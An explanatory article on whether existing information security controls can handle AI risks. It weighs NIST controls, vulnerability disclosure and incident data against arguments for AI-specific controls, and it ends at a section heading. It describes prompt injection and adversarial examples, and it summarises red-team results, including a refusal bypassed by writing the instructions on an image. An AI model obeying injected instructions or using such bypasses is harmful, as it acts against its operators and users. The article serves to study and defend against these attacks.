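# Do Traditional Information Security Controls Suffice for AI Risks?

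## What are traditional security controls, and which AI risks are in dispute?

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the computer systems that hold it, from people and accidents that could expose it, corrupt it or make it unavailable. Organisations do this with security controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that reduce security risks. Examples include password prompts and yearly courses on suspicious email.

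AI systems run on the same computers and networks as other software, and much of what protects a payroll database protects them too. They also fail in ways that a payroll database does not. Altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object. A hiring model can reject one group of applicants more often than another even when nobody has tampered with it. Researchers and public agencies disagree about whether such risks require new kinds of controls. Some hold the extension view, that existing security practice, adapted where needed, can handle AI risks. Others hold the distinct-controls view, that AI systems need controls that existing practice does not contain.

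### What security protects

Security practitioners sort harms by three properties that information can lose. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see it. Integrity means nobody changes or destroys it improperly. Availability means the people who need it can get it reliably and in time. A hospital's patient records lose confidentiality if they leak, integrity if someone tampers with a dosage in them, and availability if ransomware locks them.

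*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may use. It defines security controls as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and that manage information security risk. Even a serious harm fits this definition poorly if it leaves all three properties intact.

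### Controls, baselines and policies

The catalogue groups its controls by subject into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management. Practitioners also sort controls by whether they prevent an incident, detect it or correct what allowed it. Organisational controls work through people and procedures rather than technology. The table gives one NIST control of each type. NIST does not state the conditions in the last column, but each control depends on them.

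| Type | Control | What the organisation does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Access enforcement | Lets a user or program reach a file or function only if the access policy authorises it | The attacker needs access that the policy denies |
| Detective | Audit record review | Reads system logs at set intervals for inappropriate or unusual activity, and reports it | Someone can describe what unusual activity looks like |
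| Corrective | Flaw remediation | Finds and corrects flaws, tests the updates, installs them within a set time | Someone can locate the flaw and remove it |
| Organisational | Literacy training | Trains users, managers and contractors when they join and at intervals afterwards | People can recognise the attack when they see it |

Input validation and integrity verification also matter for AI. Input validation means checking that input fits a definition of what is acceptable. NIST gives the example of a form field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects "387", "abc" and "%K%". Input validation also guards against injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in data and a program runs them by mistake. Integrity verification means using tools such as cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) to detect unauthorised changes to software or data.

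Many control texts contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it reviews its logs, what counts as unusual and how fast it installs a patch. Two organisations can therefore have the same control in place and get very different protection from it.

A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls for systems of a given importance. US federal practice has low, moderate and high baselines, for systems whose failure would do limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic harm respectively. STIGViewer, a website that republishes the NIST catalogue, lists input validation under the moderate and high baselines only, so a low-impact system can meet its baseline without it. Organisations can also build a control overlay by selecting controls from the catalogue and adjusting and supplementing them for a particular kind of system.

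Security controls enforce a security policy, the set of rules for how a system and its parts should behave where security is at stake. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow an attacker to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. They take this definition from the CERT Coordination Center, the vulnerability-handling group at Carnegie Mellon University where two of them work. Vulnerabilities can come from programming mistakes, configurations, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems or changes in a system's environment.

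Because the definition covers "implicit" rules, flaws in a model's behaviour can count as vulnerabilities without any new vocabulary. For example, no bank writes down that its cheque reader must not mistake a 1 for a 7 because of a faint pencil dot, but the bank would object if someone exploited that mistake. The definition therefore supports the extension view, at least as a way of describing the problem.

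Remediation removes a vulnerability, usually by patching or retiring the system. Mitigation leaves it in place but lowers the likelihood or impact of exploitation, for instance by dividing up a network or filtering the traffic that reaches the weak component. Security teams use both every day on ordinary software, so a flaw that nobody can remove does not by itself show that traditional practice has failed, though it does mean that teams must rely entirely on mitigation.

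### How a trained model differs from written code

A programmer who wants a bank's software to refuse overdrafts writes a rule that rejects any payment larger than the balance. A reviewer can read the rule, compare it with the specification and correct it.

A machine-learning model contains no such line. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the model as a set of parameters, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of them. In a neural network these are numbers that set the strength of connections between simple units. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match patterns in a body of data. Where the data come with right answers attached, training typically looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make this average small:

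$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training examples, $y_i$ is its right answer, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output and $L$ measures how wrong that output is. The sum covers only the training examples. Developers hope that good behaviour carries over to new inputs and test whether it does, but no specification lists the right output for each new input.

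Lohn describes a common image classifier that labeled a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered building at Georgetown, a "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. Lohn calls this a good guess, because the classifier had no category for schools or universities. But no document specified the correct answer. An input check can confirm that a file is an image of the right size and format, but no comparable definition exists for an image that the model will classify correctly.

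Training also picks up whatever patterns the data contain, including prejudices, because the formula above does not distinguish them from useful patterns. If past hiring decisions favoured men, a model that fits those decisions closely will tend to favour men as well.

Lohn concludes that developers often cannot patch machine-learning vulnerabilities as they would patch traditional software. When a model makes an error, there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. Developers can retrain the model on different data, but this changes many parameters at once and may fix one error while creating another. The difference from traditional software is partly one of degree, since few large programs have a complete specification either. In most of them, though, an engineer can trace a wrong output to the instructions that produced it.

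The model is only one component of an AI system, alongside databases, networks, sensors and often people, and the software that runs it has ordinary bugs. Spring and colleagues cite a buffer overflow, a classic memory error, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and they note that existing vulnerability management handles such bugs without difficulty. As of 2020, it had seldom been used for flaws in an algorithm itself. They date the last such case in conventional computing to around 2008, when attacks on MD5, a function for fingerprinting files, became practical. The dispute is about flaws in what a model has learned, rather than ordinary bugs like the buffer overflow.

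### The risks in dispute

The dispute concerns attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems, not attacks that use AI. A fraudster who uses a language model to write a convincing email is attacking the reader, and the model is only a tool. In 2019, by contrast, the Chinese technology company Tencent demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars, two of which targeted machine-learning components. One of those two made a car veer while driving.

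Some security products are themselves AI systems, so they can be targets too. Lohn describes how an attacker might defeat an antivirus program that learns from the code it sees. The attacker would first circulate harmless code that resembles the planned malware, then release the malware once the program has learned to regard such code as safe.

Five risks account for most of the disagreement.

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives the wrong output. After Lohn made small changes to the Healy Hall photograph, the classifier was 99.9 percent confident that it showed a triceratops, while to human eyes the two pictures looked the same.
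- Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The antivirus case is an instance.
- Extraction takes information out of a model through its answers. An attacker who records enough inputs and outputs can build a close copy of the model, or can work out details of the data behind it, such as patients' medical information.
- Prompt injection is text, in content that a language model processes, that the model treats as an instruction against the wishes of its operator. A web page might contain a sentence telling an AI assistant to forward its user's mail.
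- Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or decisions that disadvantages a group of people.

Prompt injection becomes more serious once a model can act as well as answer. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs the inferences, tools and actions open to it at the moment it acts. "Action control" is their own term, not an established one, but the distinction is useful because an assistant with proper access to a mailbox can still do something with it that nobody wanted.

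These risks fit the three properties less neatly than they first appear to. Lohn classes adversarial examples and poisoning mainly as attacks on integrity and extraction as an attack on confidentiality, and says availability attacks have drawn the least attention. For Lohn, an attack on integrity is one that causes a model to make mistakes, whereas NIST's integrity verification detects unauthorised changes to software and data. In the triceratops example, the attacker altered an image of their own and not the model, so checking the model's files would have found nothing wrong. Both usages are reasonable, but a defender who reads "integrity verification" in Lohn's sense will expect it to catch attacks that it can't detect.

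Algorithmic bias is the risk that fits traditional security controls worst. A hiring model can be biased even if its data stays secret, nobody has tampered with it, it never goes down and no attacker is involved. Privacy offers a precedent, because privacy risks can also arise without a break-in, from the processing of personal data itself. NIST defines privacy controls separately from security controls, but the 2020 edition of its catalogue merged the two into a single list. The precedent can therefore be used to argue either for handling bias within security practice or for giving it separate controls.

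### Three meanings of "suffice"

People who say that existing controls suffice for AI, or that they do not, may be making any of three claims:

1. Existing controls already name the risk. Somebody can find an entry in a catalogue that covers it.
2. Existing processes can handle the risk once an organisation has adapted them. The same teams can take in a report, analyse it, decide on a response and follow it up.
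3. Applying the controls brings the risk down to a level the organisation can tolerate.

Naming a risk is the easiest of these to show and the least informative. NIST publishes tables that match its controls with those of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Although both documents cover the same subject, NIST warns readers not to assume equivalence from the tables alone, because the matches are not always one-to-one and the analysis can be subjective. A table that matches security controls with AI attacks deserves at least as much caution. It might naturally pair "input validation" with "adversarial example", for instance, without showing whether any validator can tell an altered photograph from the original.

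To say that a risk is handled is to describe what an organisation does about it. Spring and colleagues divide vulnerability management into six services: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. A competent team could take a flaw in a model through all six and still have no way to remove it. The work would be worth doing, since the people who run the system would at least know about the flaw and could limit what depends on it, but it would not make the system safe to rely on.

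The hardest claim to establish is that controls reduce risk to an acceptable level, and this is the claim that matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy a system. NIST treats risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. It calls a control effective if it contributes to reducing risk, and defines risk tolerance as the level of risk, or of uncertainty, that an organisation finds acceptable. A control can therefore be effective without being sufficient. If a filter stops 95 percent of malicious inputs, an attacker who can freely send 1,000 of them will get about 50 through. That may not matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it plainly does in a car, so whether a control suffices depends on the system.

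Some of the apparent conflict disappears when these claims are kept separate. Spring and colleagues ask how vulnerability management could adapt to machine learning, which is a question about how to handle vulnerabilities. Lohn reports that attackers easily defeated the defensive techniques of 2020, which bears on whether defenses reduce the risk enough. Both can be right, because a real disagreement requires opposite answers to the same question.

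The word "existing" also needs care, because the catalogue keeps growing. The 2020 edition added a family of controls for supply chains, and NIST issued a further release in August 2025 with three new controls or enhancements. If NIST adds an entry written for AI, supporters of the extension view can count it as one more adaptation, while supporters of distinct controls can reply that the old entries must have been inadequate. The entry's place in the catalogue therefore does little to settle the dispute, and it is more useful to ask whether the entry requires organisations to do something that the earlier controls did not.

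Certificates can be misread in a similar way. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate attests that an organisation has a process for assessing its risks and for choosing and reviewing controls, but it does not guarantee that those controls will keep attackers out. The attack on SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, shows how far process and outcome can differ. In 2020 the company shipped updates to its Orion product into which attackers had planted a backdoor during the build, and thousands of customers installed them. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so a customer who checked it before installing, which is a standard integrity control, would have found it valid. A certificate for the supplier's management process would not have revealed the backdoor either.

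## Why do some researchers say existing security can be extended to AI?

Three American texts published between 2021 and 2023 set out the view that existing security can be extended to AI, and some of the same people worked on them. Jonathan Spring, a co-author of the 2020 study of vulnerability management, commented on a draft of one text, helped organise the workshop that led to another, and co-wrote the third. James Dempsey of Stanford co-wrote the earliest and helped organise the same workshop. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent texts would be.

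### AI as the default case in security policy

Dempsey and Grotto (2021) argue in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that subverting an AI model is one more way to attack an organisation, because models are software and usually run alongside other software. They conclude that cybersecurity policies should include AI by default, and that policymakers should write new rules only where AI raises problems that existing rules don't cover. Grotto and two other colleagues had already told NIST that AI risks should count as extensions of other digital risks unless somebody proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on those who say AI needs distinct controls.

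Dempsey and Grotto most wanted to extend vulnerability disclosure, in which outside researchers report flaws to whoever makes or runs a product. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already required US civilian agencies to have disclosure programmes. Dempsey and Grotto recommended that such programmes cover training data, algorithms and models as well as code. Someone who discovered that a fraud detector ignores payments with an odd reference number would then know where to report it.

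Applying existing security policies to AI poses what Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a dilemma. If AI is software, existing policies already cover it and should not need to mention it. But organisations had long treated AI as outside the rules, and many might not realise that a policy included AI unless the policy named it. Dempsey proposes assuming that AI is covered while, in the short run, still naming it explicitly.

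By extending old practices, Dempsey and Grotto aim to reduce AI risk rather than eliminate it. They accept that some of AI's weaknesses have no known fix, and say that the right decision is sometimes not to deploy a system at all. They consider only deliberate attacks and leave unintentional failures as a separate question.

### The 2022 workshop

In July 2022 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on technology and governance brought together industry cybersecurity staff and AI red-teamers (who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses), academics who study attacks on machine learning, lawyers and government officials. Seventeen people, including staff of Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind and CISA, signed the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), by Musser, Spring and colleagues. Lohn, whose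 *Hacking AI* had been pessimistic about defences, was one of the meeting's organisers.

The participants thought that AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary software flaws, notably in being harder to patch, but not by enough to justify separate processes. They agreed that existing tools were probably broad enough to manage "many types" of AI vulnerabilities. These tools include the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how serious each one is.

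This conclusion covers how to handle AI risks, but not whether doing so makes a system safe enough to use. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to rely more on mitigation than on remediation, and to leave some systems online with known vulnerabilities. They also warn against giving the work to existing security teams without more training and resources, because those teams often lack the skills to assess flaws in a model. So an organisation could keep its procedures but would need people with the right skills to carry them out.

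The participants held the same view about law. Musser and colleagues suggest extending and adapting cybersecurity law rather than regulating AI security separately, and they saw no need yet to amend anti-hacking laws. This is the weakest part of their case, because the law they want to extend has large gaps. They acknowledge that no comprehensive US statute puts clear cybersecurity duties on most companies, and that courts have decided almost no liability cases on the merits. Much of the main federal anti-hacking law depends on "unauthorized access", but someone may be able to attack an AI system without it by uploading a doctored picture through a public web form. Musser and colleagues reply that malicious attacks of this kind are probably illegal under other laws, and that a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad.

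Their recommendations had the support of most participants, but individual signatories did not necessarily endorse each one.

### The argument that AI is software

A 2023 CISA blog post by Lai and Spring, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, makes the bluntest case for extending existing security to AI. They argue that AI is a type of software, so the practices people already expect in software design, testing, deployment and vulnerability management should apply to it. They say AI engineers have skipped too many of these practices and built up technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. For example, they want programs that open model files to guard against files that run hidden code. They also want AI flaws to get CVE identifiers, and models and their data to be listed in software bills of materials, which record the components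 of a piece of software.

Lai and Spring concede that problems specific to AI will remain after engineers have done all this. Adversarial inputs, for example, can make cars misbehave or hide objects from security cameras. Security practitioners' standard list of software weaknesses already includes "improper input validation", and Lai and Spring think adversarial inputs are conceptually similar to it but "practically different". They don't offer a remedy for these inputs.

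Their main argument concerns priorities. Problems specific to AI matter primarily once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants a false output can fool the model or can break into the server and change the output directly. If either route achieves the goal, a rational attacker pays only for the cheaper one:

$$\text{cost of attack} = \min(C_{\text{software}},\, C_{\text{model}})$$

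If breaking into the server costs an attacker $1,000 and fooling the model costs $50,000, doubling the cost of fooling the model doesn't make the system more expensive to attack, while securing the server does so immediately. But once the server costs more to attack than the model, the model limits the system's security. An organisation can therefore use this argument to decide what to fix first, but not to conclude that it can stop there.

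Lai and Spring's argument also assumes that the software is the easier target. Someone can easily control what a camera sees by holding up a doctored sign, without access to the server behind it. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on which routes attackers find easy in practice.

### Ordinary bugs that mislead models

Ordinary software bugs can make machine-learning programs give wrong answers. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for such bugs by adapting fuzzing, a standard technique in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. A wrong answer does not normally cause a crash, so they added code that forced one whenever the answer changed. The tool started with a photograph in which OpenCV, a widely used image library, detected a face, and altered the file until OpenCV no longer found one. The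 face was still plainly visible, but OpenCV missed it because of a bug in the code that renders images.

Exploiting a bug in an AI program's code can produce a result that looks just like a successful adversarial example, but a programmer can find the bug and correct it. Stevens and colleagues found seven such bugs in four open-source programs. Six were exploitable, and three received CVE identifiers. They argue that these bugs allow strictly more powerful attacks than adversarial inputs do. An adversarial input changes only what the attacker submits, whereas a memory error might let the attacker corrupt data the program has taken from everyone else.

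The study supports the claim that AI needs ordinary patching. It is weaker evidence for ordinary input checks, because most of the images that crashed OpenCV were valid. It also shows what attackers could do with access to the source code, but not whether they do it.

### What phishers did to a deployed detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of actual attacks. A gradient here measures how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Researchers use gradients to find the smallest change that will fool a model, and much of the academic literature on adversarial examples is about such attacks.

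The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which used several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages and sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, 9,174 of the pages it sent them imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

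The tricks on those 100 pages were crude. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Most of these methods stop software from reading the text in a logo, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these attackers probably did not compute gradients, though they "cannot make such claims with certainty", because the finished page doesn't show how it was made.

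The sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Analysts would never have seen a page that an attacker had optimised well enough for the detector to pass it with high confidence.

More importantly, a logo blurred to confuse a classifier is a crude adversarial example. These phishers attacked what the model had learned to get past the detector, with little effort and some success, rather than stealing a password or exploiting an unpatched server. The study is good evidence that defenders should worry less about gradient-based attacks. But to support the view that existing security can be extended to AI, it would have to show that attackers avoid targeting models, and it doesn't.

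The same paper supports the extension view better with its account of how Facebook fights spam. Facebook checks whether a script is behind an action, whether the account has legitimate access and whether its activity looks abnormal. Models that judge the content come last. The earlier checks are mostly well-known security practice, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a spammer has to get past all of them, usually without learning which one blocked the last attempt. An attack that needs thousands of trial queries to the content model would probably fail at the check for automation.

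In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reported, citing Apruzzese's work, that there was no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradient-based attacks to evade network intrusion detection. Intruders normally can't see inside the detector or query it, so they have little chance of computing the gradients these attacks need.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

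Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report on over 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For instance, to get illegal content from a model that refused typed requests, they submitted an image with the instructions written on it.

Their clearest example of an ordinary flaw is a video-processing application that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common tool for handling video. A malicious video file could make the server send requests to internal systems that the attacker could not reach directly. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, and the product team fixed it by conventional means, updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment without network access.

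However, only one of the paper's five case studies is of this kind. The others concern a model that produced illegal content, a model that could run scams, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender bias in generated images. The team tests for harmful content as well as security, so this proportion doesn't show how common each problem is, but it does make the paper an odd source to cite for the view that AI brings little new. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. They advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output.

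Some researchers expect existing security methods to contain prompt injection as they did buffer overflows. Buffer overflows were a leading cause of break-ins in the early 2000s, and layers of defence have since largely contained them without eliminating them. This forecast rests on an imperfect analogy, because programmers can patch a buffer overflow but can't patch prompt injection in the same way.

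### Exposed keys, unsafe files and excess permissions

Data from 2025 and 2026 show that ordinary security weaknesses are very common around AI systems. Most of these figures count weaknesses that an attacker could use, rather than actual attacks.

Credentials are the clearest case. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of GitHub, the code-sharing site, that found an 81 percent rise in leaked keys and passwords for AI services in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, although only 2,117 were valid. Anyone who finds a working key can use the service without fooling a model.

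Many people also leave AI software open to the internet. According to public reports collected in *ASTELD* (2026), over 500,000 installations of the AI agent OpenClaw were reachable online by late March 2026, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. OpenClaw also stored its keys unencrypted. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the risks of such supporting software as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence".

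Model files can be dangerous in themselves, as Lai and Spring warned. Some formats allow a file to contain code that runs when someone loads the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a database that by January 2026 had flagged 16,977 models for such hidden code, for backdoors or for unsafe operations that run when the model is in use. Add-ons for AI agents have similar problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of 31,132 "skills", small packages that give an agent new abilities, which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of them. The survey attributes these vulnerabilities to the lack of permission systems, sandboxing and code signing, long-established controls that the makers of these agents had left out.

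Figures on excess permissions come mainly from companies that sell remedies for them. Tenable found that 18 percent of organisations had given AI services administrative permissions that they rarely audited. Teleport, which sells identity management, interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) reports that organisations that gave AI systems excessive permissions had 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that did not. Careless organisations probably have more incidents for other reasons too, so permissions may not explain the whole difference.

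Developers' own reports also support extending existing security to AI. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorted security issues that developers had raised in AI projects into four themes. The most common theme was the software itself, with 945 issues, ahead of external tools, models and data. Insecure default settings and user misconfiguration were common causes.

The largest attempt to count incidents comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks. For its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk. It would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk,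 Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking, and prompt injection stayed first.

Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, ranks third. In OWASP's announcement of the list (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. Some incidents involving excessive agency could reasonably be classified either as having an ordinary cause or as an attack on the model's behaviour, such as when a malicious email causes an assistant to delete files that it should never have been able to reach.

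Smaller collections of incidents can produce very different results. Adversa AI, a security company, attributes 35.3 percent of documented AI incidents to prompt-based attacks, which would make them the most common type. But its report draws lessons from 16 cases, and if the percentage comes from those, it is based on about six incidents.

### Attacks that nobody records

The main objection to all these counts is that attacks on a model's behaviour are harder to notice than leaked keys. A scanner can search millions of public files for text that looks like a key, but no comparable search finds every time someone misled a model. Musser and colleagues themselves note that detecting such attacks may take machine-learning expertise that security teams lack, that organisations have little incentive to disclose them, and that nobody systematically tracks which models are in use and what is wrong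 with them.

The effect could be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 recorded incidents had ordinary causes and 20 were attacks on models, but that ordinary incidents were five times as likely to be recorded. Attacks on models would then have outnumbered ordinary incidents by 100 to 80, although nobody knows the real ratio.

The choice of databases adds to the problem. OWASP drew partly on public vulnerability databases, which exist to record flaws in software products, so they are better suited to recording an unpatched server than a misled chatbot. The AI Incident Database has grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but Musser and colleagues note that it relies on public reporting and mostly covers failures and misuse rather than deliberate manipulation.

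OWASP gives another reason to distrust the low count for prompt injection: teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. This explanation, if true, supports the extension view as much as it weakens it, because it means some combination of controls is working. Telling successful defence from poor detection would require knowing how many attacks people attempted, which incident databases don't record.

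Supporters of the extension view have a partial reply. Apruzzese and colleagues found only simple tricks in their phishing pages, which came from a detector's internal logs, so companies' reluctance to report attacks could not have affected the sample. The public record can also exaggerate attacks on models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. Some were the work of academics with no malicious purpose, and in others the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal.

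The case for fixing ordinary weaknesses first doesn't depend on how many attacks on models go undetected, since a valid key on a public website is dangerous either way. But the available data can't support the claim that attacks on models are rare. Although few attacks had been recorded, Musser and colleagues expected them to become more frequent, and wrote that the many easily exploited flaws in ordinary software should not distract anyone from dealing with AI vulnerabilities now.

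## Why do others say AI needs controls of its own?

The workshop that rejected separate processes for AI flaws also produced one of the clearest lists of how those flaws differ from ordinary ones. People who hold the distinct-controls view accept much the same list and draw the opposite conclusion from it. Musser and colleagues name four differences:

1. AI flaws generally arise from the training data and the training algorithm together, so developers often can't predict them before they have trained the model.
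2. Patching a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its normal work. Sometimes no patch is feasible.
3. Flaws can come and go as an organisation updates its model, or exist in only one of many local versions.
4. It is often unclear what counts as a flaw.

### How much each difference matters

A reviewer can find a buffer overflow in a program before anyone runs it, but a model can't be inspected until training ends, and the cause of a flaw may lie in the data. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) cites a skin-cancer detector that treated ruler markings as a sign of melanoma, because most of the malignant growths in its training photographs had a ruler beside them. Reviewing the code would not have revealed this, though reviewing the photographs might have. The case is a good argument for checking training data,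 but a weaker one that testing fails for models in some new way, since nobody can try every input to a large conventional program either.

The difficulty of patching is more serious, because much of security practice assumes that flaws can be patched. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle changes to pictures. The winner's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent and it needed extra training on over a billion images, yet altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. An organisation that expects few attacks might reasonably refuse such a patch. Fixing one weakness can also open another. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image, for example, may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none.

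Cost can rule out a fix even when developers know what to do. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model, but decided that fixing the bug was not worth the estimated $4.6 million.

Companies do sometimes patch models, however. Spring and colleagues point to a 2019 flaw in Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models", and the flaw has an ordinary entry in the CVE list. Apple released no details, so outsiders can't judge how complete the fix was.

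Models that change after release cause trouble for defenders who rely on version numbers. Security teams normally find vulnerable machines by checking which version of a program each one runs, and verify a patch by comparing its cryptographic hash with the one the vendor published. Lohn and Hoffman note that neither method works well if every user's copy is slightly different. For example, a phone that adapts to its owner's face might accept a deceptive image that every other phone would reject. These differences also hinder attackers, since an attack built for one version may not work on another. The problem mostly disappears when one company runs a single model on its own servers for all its customers, because the company knows which version is in use.

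Deciding what counts as a flaw is hard because models make mistakes without any attacker. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make facial recognition less reliable. Few people would call wearing them an attack, but it has the same effect as one. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) adds that a reported problem in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, anyone can collect about 50 errors from 1,000 ordinary inputs without showing that the model has a flaw beyond its normal error rate.

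Spring and colleagues suggest treating the acceptable error rate as the security policy, so that an attacker who can make a model fail at will has clearly violated it. This would work for a classifier with a measured error rate, although they admit that security analysts find policies based on probabilities hard to reason about. Musser and colleagues concede that uncertainty about what counts as a flaw is not necessarily unique to AI. Several workshop participants nonetheless thought AI vulnerabilities resemble algorithmic bias, in some important respects, more than they resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities.

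### Academic, professional and commercial supporters

Shukla and colleagues, at the MIT Sloan School of Management, interviewed 20 people in 15 organisations, including nine managers, four developers and four security specialists. Interviewees repeatedly worried that nobody could tell a valid output from a tampered one. Organisations buy AI systems to find patterns that people would miss, so a surprising answer might be a discovery or a sign of an attack. One interviewee asked how an operator could tell whether a system was "just acting up" or under attack. Shukla and colleagues conclude that AI brings management problems of its own, but they also want organisations to keep the usual countermeasures. Their method probably encouraged that conclusion, because one of their standard questions was how managing security differs for AI.

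*Position* (2024), an academic paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, goes further and argues that adapting existing reporting processes to AI is bound to fail.

The bluntest statements come from companies that sell AI security products. Pearcy (2025), in *Why Traditional Cybersecurity Won’t “Fix” AI*, argues that a flaw in a model is a learned behaviour spread across billions of parameters, so filtering prompts or retraining on safer data treats only the symptoms. The article appeared on the website of HiddenLayer, a security company, and ends by promoting its platform. Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief security and trust officer, makes a similar case in *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI*, which lists data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model theft as attacks that firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection were not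 built to stop. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* says poisoning and evasion fall outside the scope of the CVE list and calls for better ways to share information about them.

A commercial motive doesn't make these arguments wrong, but the titles make stronger claims than the articles do. Pearcy and Harkins both call traditional controls essential. HiddenLayer's platform offers an inventory of models, supply-chain checks, security testing and monitoring, and Pearcy writes that these build on "proven cybersecurity principles". They differ from traditional controls mainly in what the tests and monitors look for, such as malicious prompts or signs that someone has manipulated a model, so the whole platform is compatible with the extension view.

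### How security teams number, classify and score flaws

Vulnerability management is a good test of the two views because it has written rules that people can try to apply to a model. Security teams use three main tools for it.

A CVE identifier normally names one flaw in one product, such as a bug in versions 3.2.9 and earlier of some program. CVE Numbering Authorities, which are often the makers of the products, issue the identifiers. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of mistake, such as "buffer overflow". A particular overflow in a particular web browser gets a CVE identifier. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much harm would follow.

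If a flaw has no CVE identifier, the people responsible for fixing it may never hear of it. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. Commercial scanners also tend to match installed software versions against known flaws.

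### A warning about a whole class of models

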